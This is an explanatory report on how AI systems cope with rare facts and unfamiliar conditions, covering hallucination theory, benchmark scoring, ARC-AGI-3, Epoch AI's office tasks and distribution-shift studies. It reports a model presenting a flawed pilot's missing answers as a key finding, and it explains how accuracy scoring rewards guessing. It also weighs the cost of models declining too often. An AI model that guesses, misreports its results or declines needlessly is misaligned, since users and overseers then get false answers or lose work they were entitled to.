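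The numbers in this example are made up, but the reasoning applies to any hazard that is a small part of all driving. It also means the absence of injuries so far is weak evidence. Even if none of Austin's 24 recorded passes hurt anyone, a standard calculation at 95% confidence allows a true injury risk of up to about 12% per pass. The count of passes alone cannot show that the risk is lower, but it probably is far lower, since Waymo says the cars' systems for detecting people kept working as they drove past the buses.

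An average over injuries also leaves out other kinds of harm. Someone could have died because the blackout delayed an ambulance, and Waymo's figure would not have changed because it counts only crashes. Even for the crashes it includes, the average doesn't show whether the car drove carefully enough. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. The company reported minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove carefully enough for that place and time.

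Cars running the same software share its faults. If one human driver misjudges a school bus, drivers elsewhere are no more likely to do so, but every car that received Waymo's August software had the same fault. The repair reached all 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, which no campaign to educate human drivers could match. Such a fleet therefore tends to have long periods with few errors and short periods in which the same error recurs, and an average over many months hides this pattern.

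To judge how the cars handle school buses, a regulator needs to know how many times they failed and how many times they could have failed. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the second number, how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing failures by encounters for each software version would show whether the November update lowered the failure rate. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require the same two numbers for people, but the stop-arm cameras on Austin's buses record only the vehicles that fail to wait.

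## Language models asked about rare facts

A language model with no reliable answer can reply "I don't know", much as a robotaxi unsure whether to cross a junction can ask a person. Often, though, it produces a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters. The researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

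Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many texts repeat it, and each repetition adjusts the model's parameters towards the right date. A birthday that appears in a single obituary has very little effect on training, and one that never appears has none. Models can still answer many questions they haven't seen if the answers follow a pattern, such as adding two numbers that never appeared together in the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so learning many of them doesn't help a model with one it hasn't seen.

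### Estimating what the training text left out

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often facts missing from a training set will come up, even though nobody can list them. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once.

Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions concern people who appear only once. A mention picked at random has a 20% chance of concerning someone who appears nowhere in the other 9,999. If the next mention comes from the same source, it is like one picked at random, so the chance that it concerns someone new is also about 20%.

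Kalai and colleagues turn this estimate into a floor on the errors of a *base model*, a model that has been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. With a once-seen share of 20%, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. A blind guess at an unseen person's birthday is right one time in 365, so the expected figure is very slightly lower, 19.9%. The theorem itself allows for bad luck in the sample. With probability at least 99%,

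error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the once-seen share, E the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N the number of training examples and δ a measure of miscalibration. With 100 million examples, a once-seen share of 20% and δ at zero, the floor is 18%. With a million examples it drops to about 8%. With the 10,000 mentions above, the third term alone is 0.90 and the theorem guarantees nothing, although Turing's estimate is still reasonable.

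The proof compares answering with an easier task, judging whether a proposed answer is true. In this example, the model accepts any date to which it gives a probability above 1/364, and the test is an equal mix of true and false birthdays. For people it has seen, the model accepts the true date and rejects the false ones. For unseen people, it gives every date a probability of 1/365, so it rejects them all, including the true one. It therefore misjudges 20% of the true birthdays, or 10% of the whole test. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in answering is at least about twice the overall misjudgement rate, minus the small corrections.

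The last correction, δ, determines which models the floor applies to. It is the gap between how often the model's own answers have a probability above 1/364 and how often the true answers in the training text do. In the example both figures are 80%, so δ is zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" about unseen people makes no errors. All of its answers have a probability above 1/364, while the figure for the training text is still 80%, so δ is 20 points and cancels the floor.

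Base models do not behave this way, because their training rewards matching the text. If δ were far from zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss, so training tends to remove the gap. Developers then train the base model further to make it a useful assistant, and this *post-training* can change its calibration. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. The floor therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did calculations with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

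The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, that each has one correct form, that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Errors in real text should raise the error rate, and any pattern in the facts should lower it. Distribution shift breaks the assumption about users. If people mostly ask a chatbot about people they cannot easily look up, unseen people will make up more than 20% of the questions. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of the bound that left out users' questions and the option of declining to answer.

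Language models also give false answers for reasons other than the rarity of a fact. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. A related model that works through the word letter by letter counted correctly, so DeepSeek-V3 failed because it lacked a method for counting the letters.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Accuracy scoring gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or for declining. A model with a 50% chance of being right therefore averages 0.5 points by guessing and zero by declining. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 points, so declining is better.

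The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let p be the chance of being right and c the cost of a wrong answer. A guess earns

p − (1 − p)c

on average, which is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than c. For a guess to pay only when p exceeds some required confidence t, the cost must be t/(1 − t). That is 1 point for a required confidence of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, apparently a slip.)

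The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One declines the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 of them right. The guessing model has the higher accuracy, 64% to 60%. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the cautious model scores 600 and the guessing model scores −440.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to these established tests instead of creating more specialised ones, and stating the required confidence in each question. A model can then adjust to the stated level. If the penalty is unstated, the test favours models that happen to be about as cautious as its designer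 wanted.

This half of the paper rests on an argument about incentives and the survey of benchmarks. It includes no experiment comparing models trained under each kind of scoring, so it doesn't show how much the scoring contributes to hallucination.

### Choosing which answers to withhold

Abstention is a form of bounded control that restricts which of a model's answers reach the user. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 400 with 95% confidence and 200 each with 80%, 50% and 10%. Suppose also that it is well calibrated, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

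| Lowest confidence allowed | Coverage (share answered) | Risk (share of answers that are wrong) | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 380 | 320 |
| 80% | 60% | 10% | 540 | 360 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 640 | 160 |
| 10% | 100% | 34% | 660 | −360 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The developer picks a point on the curve based on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the best choice is to answer every question. With a penalty of 3 points, the best cut-off is 80%, the lowest confidence in the table above 75%.

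Like the sepsis alarm's AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores. Setting the cut-off in advance also requires calibration, because answering only when confidence is above 75% produces too many wrong answers if the model's confidence scores are too high.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a list and guarantees how often the list contains the right answer, say at least 90% of the time. The developer takes 99 questions with known answers and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The 90th-lowest score becomes the cut-off. For a new question, the list contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, its right answer's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked, so it falls within the cut-off at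 least 90% of the time. The system can show the user a list with one entry and pass longer lists to a person.

The guarantee fails when the source changes. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on one date for each person, which is right for people in its training text and wrong for others. Eight of the 99 questions are about people outside the training text. Those eight have scores close to 1 and the other 91 have scores close to 0, so the cut-off is close to 0 and every list contains one date. About 92% of the lists are right.

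Then a genealogist starts using the system, and half of the new questions concern people outside the training text, which is a covariate shift. Half of the lists are now wrong, and every list still contains a single date. Repeating the procedure with 99 of the genealogist's questions would restore the 90%, but the lists would become too long to be useful, because the model's probabilities do not distinguish people in the training text from those outside it.

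Some methods aim to detect such a change without knowing the right answers. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for classifiers that keep adjusting to new data. If 5% of predictions on the original data were correct but uncertain, and 30% of predictions are uncertain now, then at least about 25% of the current predictions must be wrong, as long as correct predictions have not become uncertain much more often. The alarm worked well on the shifts the team tried. Its guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that it catches every failure. The model that gives everybody the same date would never set it off, because its uncertainty stays near zero as its errors increase.

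### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose questions that leading models found hard. The current version has 3,000 of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and each model answers them once without search or other tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

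wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) lists the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) lists the rate as 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

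Astra's rate of 59% means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. The rate is not the share of all its answers that were false. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so the rate excludes them. A wrong guess made with 10% confidence counts the same as a wrong answer given with 99% confidence.

Models with the same rate can therefore give very different numbers of false answers. The next table adds accuracy and the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Some of the figures for right and wrong answers are calculated from the published ones. The last two columns show the net score under a higher penalty for wrong answers.

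| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | If a wrong answer cost 3 | If a wrong answer cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score in the table despite having the highest hallucination rate, because it failed on only 21% of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, so wrong answers probably made up between 12% and 21% of its total. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With a 3-point penalty, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models are about level, and with a 9-point penalty, Argon leads. These higher penalties are hypothetical,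 and a model told to answer only above 90% confidence might decline more often than it did here.

A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8%. The rate also depends on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rises from 4% at medium reasoning effort to 11% at high.

The formula can also raise a model's hallucination rate when the model gives more right answers. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one question in every hundred that it now declines, its wrong answers would be 12 out of 20 failures instead of 12 out of 21, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall index of model intelligence and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. With those weights, the extra right answer would slightly lower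 Fable 5.2's score. This weighting still partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request, since a widely read ranking now penalises wrong answers.

Rates have changed a great deal within a year. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly. The Decoder put the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, at 88%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A model's tendency to guess can evidently change without loss of knowledge. The benchmark uses questions that leading models find hard, so these rates do not measure how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

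### Recognising an unfamiliar question

Abstention works only if confidence falls when a question is unfamiliar. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, where a detector gives each picture a familiarity score and flags those that score below a threshold. The simplest detectors use the model's highest class probability as the score. Others compare the picture's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes from it, with those of the training pictures, and flag the picture if it is far from all of them. Some limit unusually strong internal signals before calculating the score, and a few measure how much the picture would change the model's parameters if it were a training example.

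Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The detectors had to separate ImageNet pictures from pictures that belonged to none of its classes. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard training method, and then declined slightly. The decline was very weak (a correlation of −0.08), so the safest reading is that extra accuracy brought no further gain in detection. No detector was best for every training method. Some techniques that raise accuracy also move the model's internal representations closer together, which makes familiar and unfamiliar pictures harder to tell apart. A developer who retrains a classifier to improve its accuracy therefore needs to test the detector again.

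A question about a rare fact is harder to detect than a strange picture because it looks ordinary. "When was Adam Kalai born?" has the same form as the question about Einstein, so any warning sign has to come from the answer. One method is to ask the model several times and compare the results. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, two answers will match only about once in 365 tries. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, so this comparison would have exposed its guess. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. Kalai and colleagues also cite work showing that a model's internal signals partly indicate whether its answer is correct.

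Averaging a model's confidence over a long text can hide a single wrong detail. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, using models that copy strings of 0s and 1s. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the correct text is under the model, averaged over its symbols. The team proved that if a model of a common type copies one kind of very long string with complete confidence, it copies some other long strings wrongly while its perplexity stays close to the ideal.

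For example, a model may correctly copy a string of a thousand 0s, but also write a thousand 0s when copying a string whose last symbol is a 1. Suppose it gives 0 a probability of 99.9% at every position. The logarithm of its perplexity, which is zero for a perfect model, is 0.001 for the first string and 0.008 for the second. In use, nobody has the correct text to compare with, and the model's confidence in its own output is 99.9% throughout both copies. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, showed the same trend with more noise. The proof concerns very long strings, but a biography with one invented date could similarly pass a check of average confidence because the ordinary words around the date keep the average high.

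### Search tools and the cost of declining too often

A model with search can look up an obscure birthday instead of remembering it. AA-Omniscience tests models without search, so its rates overstate the problem for products that use search. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but note that scoring by plain accuracy still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

Suppose a model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly from memory, and search supplies the answers to 280 of the other 350. Without search, 350 questions remain, and with search, 70 do. A model that answers 59% of the remaining questions wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the rest, gives just over 200 false answers without search and 41 with it. A more cautious model that answers only 4% of them wrongly gives 14 without search and 3 with it. In this example, the cautious model without search gives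 fewer false answers than the guessing model with search. But search helps the user more than caution does, because it turns 280 failures into correct answers, and caution can only turn them into "I don't know".

Search is also least reliable for rare facts, where it is needed most. If a fact appears on only one page, there is no other source to check it against, and the page may be about someone else with the same name. A model that searches only when its confidence is low also won't search when it has high confidence in a wrong answer.

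Even a model whose confidence is accurate loses right answers by declining. If it declines at 80% confidence, it gives up four right answers for each wrong one it avoids. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, which may be the case for a drug dose but probably not for a film title.

The September results on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience show this trade-off in two leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, with hallucination rates of 15% and 51%. Per hundred questions, Argon therefore gave 13 fewer right answers and about 11 fewer wrong ones than Astra. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. These totals don't show how many of the 13 Argon could not answer and how many it declined despite being confident enough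 to justify answering.

The declined questions then have to be handled elsewhere, and if people must answer them, they can pile up as the robotaxis' requests did in San Francisco. An attempt causes less trouble than a refusal when the user can check it quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, it made an exception for work such as writing new software features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful.

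## Tests built to be unlike the training data

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a set of unfamiliar games that test whether AI models can infer the rules by pressing buttons and watching what happens. A language model cannot work out a stranger's birthday, by contrast, because nothing else it has learned bears on the date. If learned systems knew only their training data, they would fail these games. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1%, and by November one of them scored 100%. That month the research group Epoch AI reported that six leading models had tried tasks from its everyday work, and that none had met the standard it expects of its staff on any of them.

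### A game without instructions

The foundation's two earlier benchmarks were puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its designers came to believe that training data now covered such puzzles well. When they gave Google's Gemini 3 grids written as numbers, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the puzzles' standard colours, which the request did not mention. Developers can also deliberately train a model on the format. They have it invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most test puzzles are similar to one the model has practised.

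ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The foundation published 25 of the games, kept 110 private and deliberately gave the private ones different mechanics.

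In cd82, a public ARC-AGI-3 game, the player must reproduce a pattern shown at the top left of the screen. One key turns a container and another pours paint, and the container's angle decides which side receives the paint. A player who understands this turns the container before pouring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and had seen what the other key did by its sixth. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

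Training data sometimes misled the two models. Across 160 recordings, they mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and others, then wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated the game cd82 as a simulation of falling sand. Winning a level could also mislead them. In another game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. It kept that assumption in the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, and never recovered.

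### How the score works

The benchmark measures how few moves a model needs on first contact. For each level it completes, the model earns

(human moves / model's moves)².

If people need 10 moves on a level and the model needs 20, it scores 25%. At 50 moves, the most it is allowed, it scores 4%, because the limit is five times the human number. Using fewer moves than people brings a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A model that matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on the third and gets stuck on the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25% for the game.

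A low score can therefore mean that a model failed levels or that it took many moves to finish them. A model that finished every level in five times the human number of moves would score 4%. One that finished only the easy first level of each game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. The leading models of March 2026 scored 0.1% to 0.5%, so they either failed most of the first levels or took far more moves than humans to finish them.

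The claim that humans can solve every game is based on tests in which ten members of the public tried each candidate game. The foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The games are therefore solvable without special training, but a typical person would not finish all of them. The human move count comes from the middle of the ranking among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up.

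### From under 1% to 100%

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup with the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The July figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives the 79% for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with memory features.

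The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the adapted one, its hidden reasoning also carries over from move to move, and the software condenses older material when the record grows long. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort turned off, compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort.

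The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to OpenAI using the 99.9% score to announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. A harness is the software around a model. The objection is fair when comparing companies, but it matters less for the claim about training data. Software that preserves a model's reasoning contains nothing about buckets of paint, so the model still had to discover the rules. The objection matters more when a harness is designed around particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one using three public games, and the foundation then tested it on the rest. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another.

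GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan. The best run cost roughly $340 a game, compared with about $13 per attempt for a human tester.

The private games' rules were not in the system's training data, so this result is strong evidence against the claim that such a system can only repeat what it has seen. But practice may explain much of the improvement. The models of March 2026 failed, but they had little preparation for the format because only three games had been public since the previous summer. Every high score came later, when developers could study 25 public games and generate imitations. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this they did. Such practice would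 not have revealed the private rules, but it could have taught a model how to investigate similar games. The human testers may have had similar help from years of playing other games.

Skill at the older puzzles evidently isn't enough to do well on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the second puzzle benchmark and 2.6% on the games. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. These models may lack practice with games, but they may also be too small or worse at managing their notes.

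Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports that, in a July 2026 test, leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers and stayed far below expert humans. That test predates GPT-6, and progress between generations of models has been fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in about six months, the best models went from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

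ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite end, whereas most work has neither.

### Theorems nobody had proved

AI has solved mathematical problems that had no known answer to copy. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In the same month, October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026; Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

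The refutation is especially informative because much published work in computer science assumed the hypothesis was true. A system that only echoed its training text would have repeated that assumption.

The training text did contain the definitions and techniques from which mathematicians build proofs. A new theorem can combine familiar steps in an order nobody has tried, and a machine can check the result. OpenAI put both its proofs into Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Checking makes even unreliable attempts useful. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, someone would have to read 5,000 plausible proofs. (These numbers are illustrative.)

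A checker also avoids the argument about the two towns, which rules out only guarantees made in advance. Lean can establish that a particular proof is correct once a model has written it, without predicting whether the model will be right about the next theorem. The bakery's owner has no comparable program to check a forecast of tomorrow's demand.

### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's office

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work rather than on tasks designed to be strange. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools. Epoch graded the results on the points it would check in an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

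In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so, as with the image classifiers, models with similar scores on standard tests behaved differently elsewhere.

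A model can average 82% without reaching the standard on any task, because one serious fault is enough for an editor to send work back. If a task had 20 separate requirements and a model met each one 95% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. If it met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time.

Some faults were matters of taste. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model crammed in too much information, whereas a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart. Others were research errors. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble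 picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These are unmodelled nuances in the sense used for the bakery. GPT-6 Astra had the number of empty runs but didn't give it the right weight. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the gaps in the newest models are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

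The headline result is harsher than the evidence supports. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Excluding tasks that models can do tends to bias the results towards failure. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. The results come from a single organisation, whose own staff did the grading.

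### New users and new regions

ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch's test differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of unfamiliar data. Three studies from 2026 hold the task fixed and change where the data comes from. Their models are smaller or more specialised than those discussed above.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied a method they called LENS to requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They divided the requests by date, region and type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote). They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 of these slices, which gave 81 models.

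Each model answered requests from a slice it had not trained on, and GPT-4o, another language model, judged its answers against those of a model that had trained on that slice. The two models had the same base model, training method and amount of data. The table averages 192 of these pairings over the three base models. The similarity scores use MAUVE, a standard measure on which 1 means identical. Two random samples of the requests scored 0.96.

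| What changed | Similarity of the requests | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate of 73% doesn't measure how bad the answers were, because a model can lose nearly every contest and still give usable answers. The largest base model did no better than the smaller ones, so doubling the size didn't help.

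Distance alone does not easily explain the results for date and type of user. Requests from different types of user were slightly more alike than requests from different dates, yet the models lost twice as often across types of user as across dates. One reason is probably that, in the date test, the rival's training data also included the earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar material.

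Repetition may be another reason, since Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send the same template with small changes. They kept the test requests out of the rival's training data, but near copies could have remained. The regional result may partly reflect language, since an example from Paris is in French even though the study was meant to use only English requests. The safest conclusion is that small models benefit a great deal from tuning on data from the people who will use them. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models.

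Performance fell much less when models predicted from tables. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without changing their parameters. In one dataset, the models predicted voter turnout in the American South from examples outside the South. In another, they predicted high levels of lead in children's blood, with the examples and test cases on opposite sides of a divide in household poverty. In the third, they predicted repayment of home loans, and the share of borrowers who repaid differed between the examples and the test cases.

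The losses in AUROC, the ranking measure used for the sepsis alarms, ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. At worst, the models ordered about six more pairs in every hundred wrongly. The change in poverty level caused the largest loss and the change of region the smallest. Models pre-trained on real tables scored highest under the new conditions, but they lost about as much as models pre-trained on artificial tables, so their advantage came from scoring higher before the change.

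Pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so if the drop in the loan result is real, something besides the repayment rate must have changed. The drop could also be noise, because the test under familiar conditions had only 278 borrowers. The study reports that every model did worse under shift, but its breakdown by type of pre-training includes a few slight gains. Two of the nine models have no result for voting because they needed too much computing power.

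### Robots that reach for the old position

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) found far larger losses in programs that control a robot arm. It builds on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a can of alphabet soup and putting it in a basket. The best programs succeed in over 95% of attempts at these tasks, but the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. The new benchmark alters the test scenes in 42 ways while keeping each task possible. It makes 22 of these changes before the robot starts, such as a different camera angle, and 20 while the robot works, such as moving an object. The researchers checked the altered tasks in six rounds of review and tested 17 programs on eight tasks.

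| | Success on familiar scenes | Success after the changes | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed before the start | 64% to 98.5% | 34% to 71% | 32 points |
| Changed during the task | 64% to 98.5% | 35% to 82% | 26.5 points |

Some of the failures suggest that programs had learned the position of the soup can instead of how to find it. When the researchers moved the can, programs still reached for its usual place. They made the same grasping movement when the can was missing, and followed nearly the same path when the instruction was a string of meaningless symbols. The researchers caution that these examples don't prove memorisation. But the examples do make it less clear that programs understood their instructions. Most programs coped well with reworded instructions, but a program that ignores its instructions would also be unaffected by rewording.

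A higher score on familiar scenes did not reliably predict a higher score on changed ones. FastWAM succeeded 97.8% of the time on familiar scenes and π0.5 93.3%, but when scenes changed during the task, FastWAM succeeded 70.1% of the time and π0.5 73.8%. Training on one collection of altered scenes did not necessarily help with another. One version of the program OpenVLA-OFT had trained on an earlier collection of altered scenes. It succeeded 59.2% of the time when scenes were changed before the task started, and a version without that training succeeded 59.3% of the time.

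### Which explanations the evidence separates

| Test | How unfamiliar was it? | Can a program check the result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | New rules in every game | Yes | Up to 100% |
| Open problems in mathematics | No known answer | Yes, with a formal proof | Several solved |
| Epoch AI's office work | Ordinary kinds of work | Mostly not | No task up to standard |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0 | Familiar tasks, altered scenes | Yes | Large drops |

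Leading models solved games and proved theorems that were new by any reasonable standard, but fell short on kinds of articles and charts that are common in training data. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the results in the table. The explanation must also involve the task or how the models were trained.

One candidate is whether a program can check the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on correctness. This fits the first three rows. The robots fit less well, because a simulator can check whether the soup is in the basket. Presumably a checker helps only when developers train against it, and robot programs learn mostly by copying demonstrations. Progress is also uneven among fields with good checkers. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6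 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

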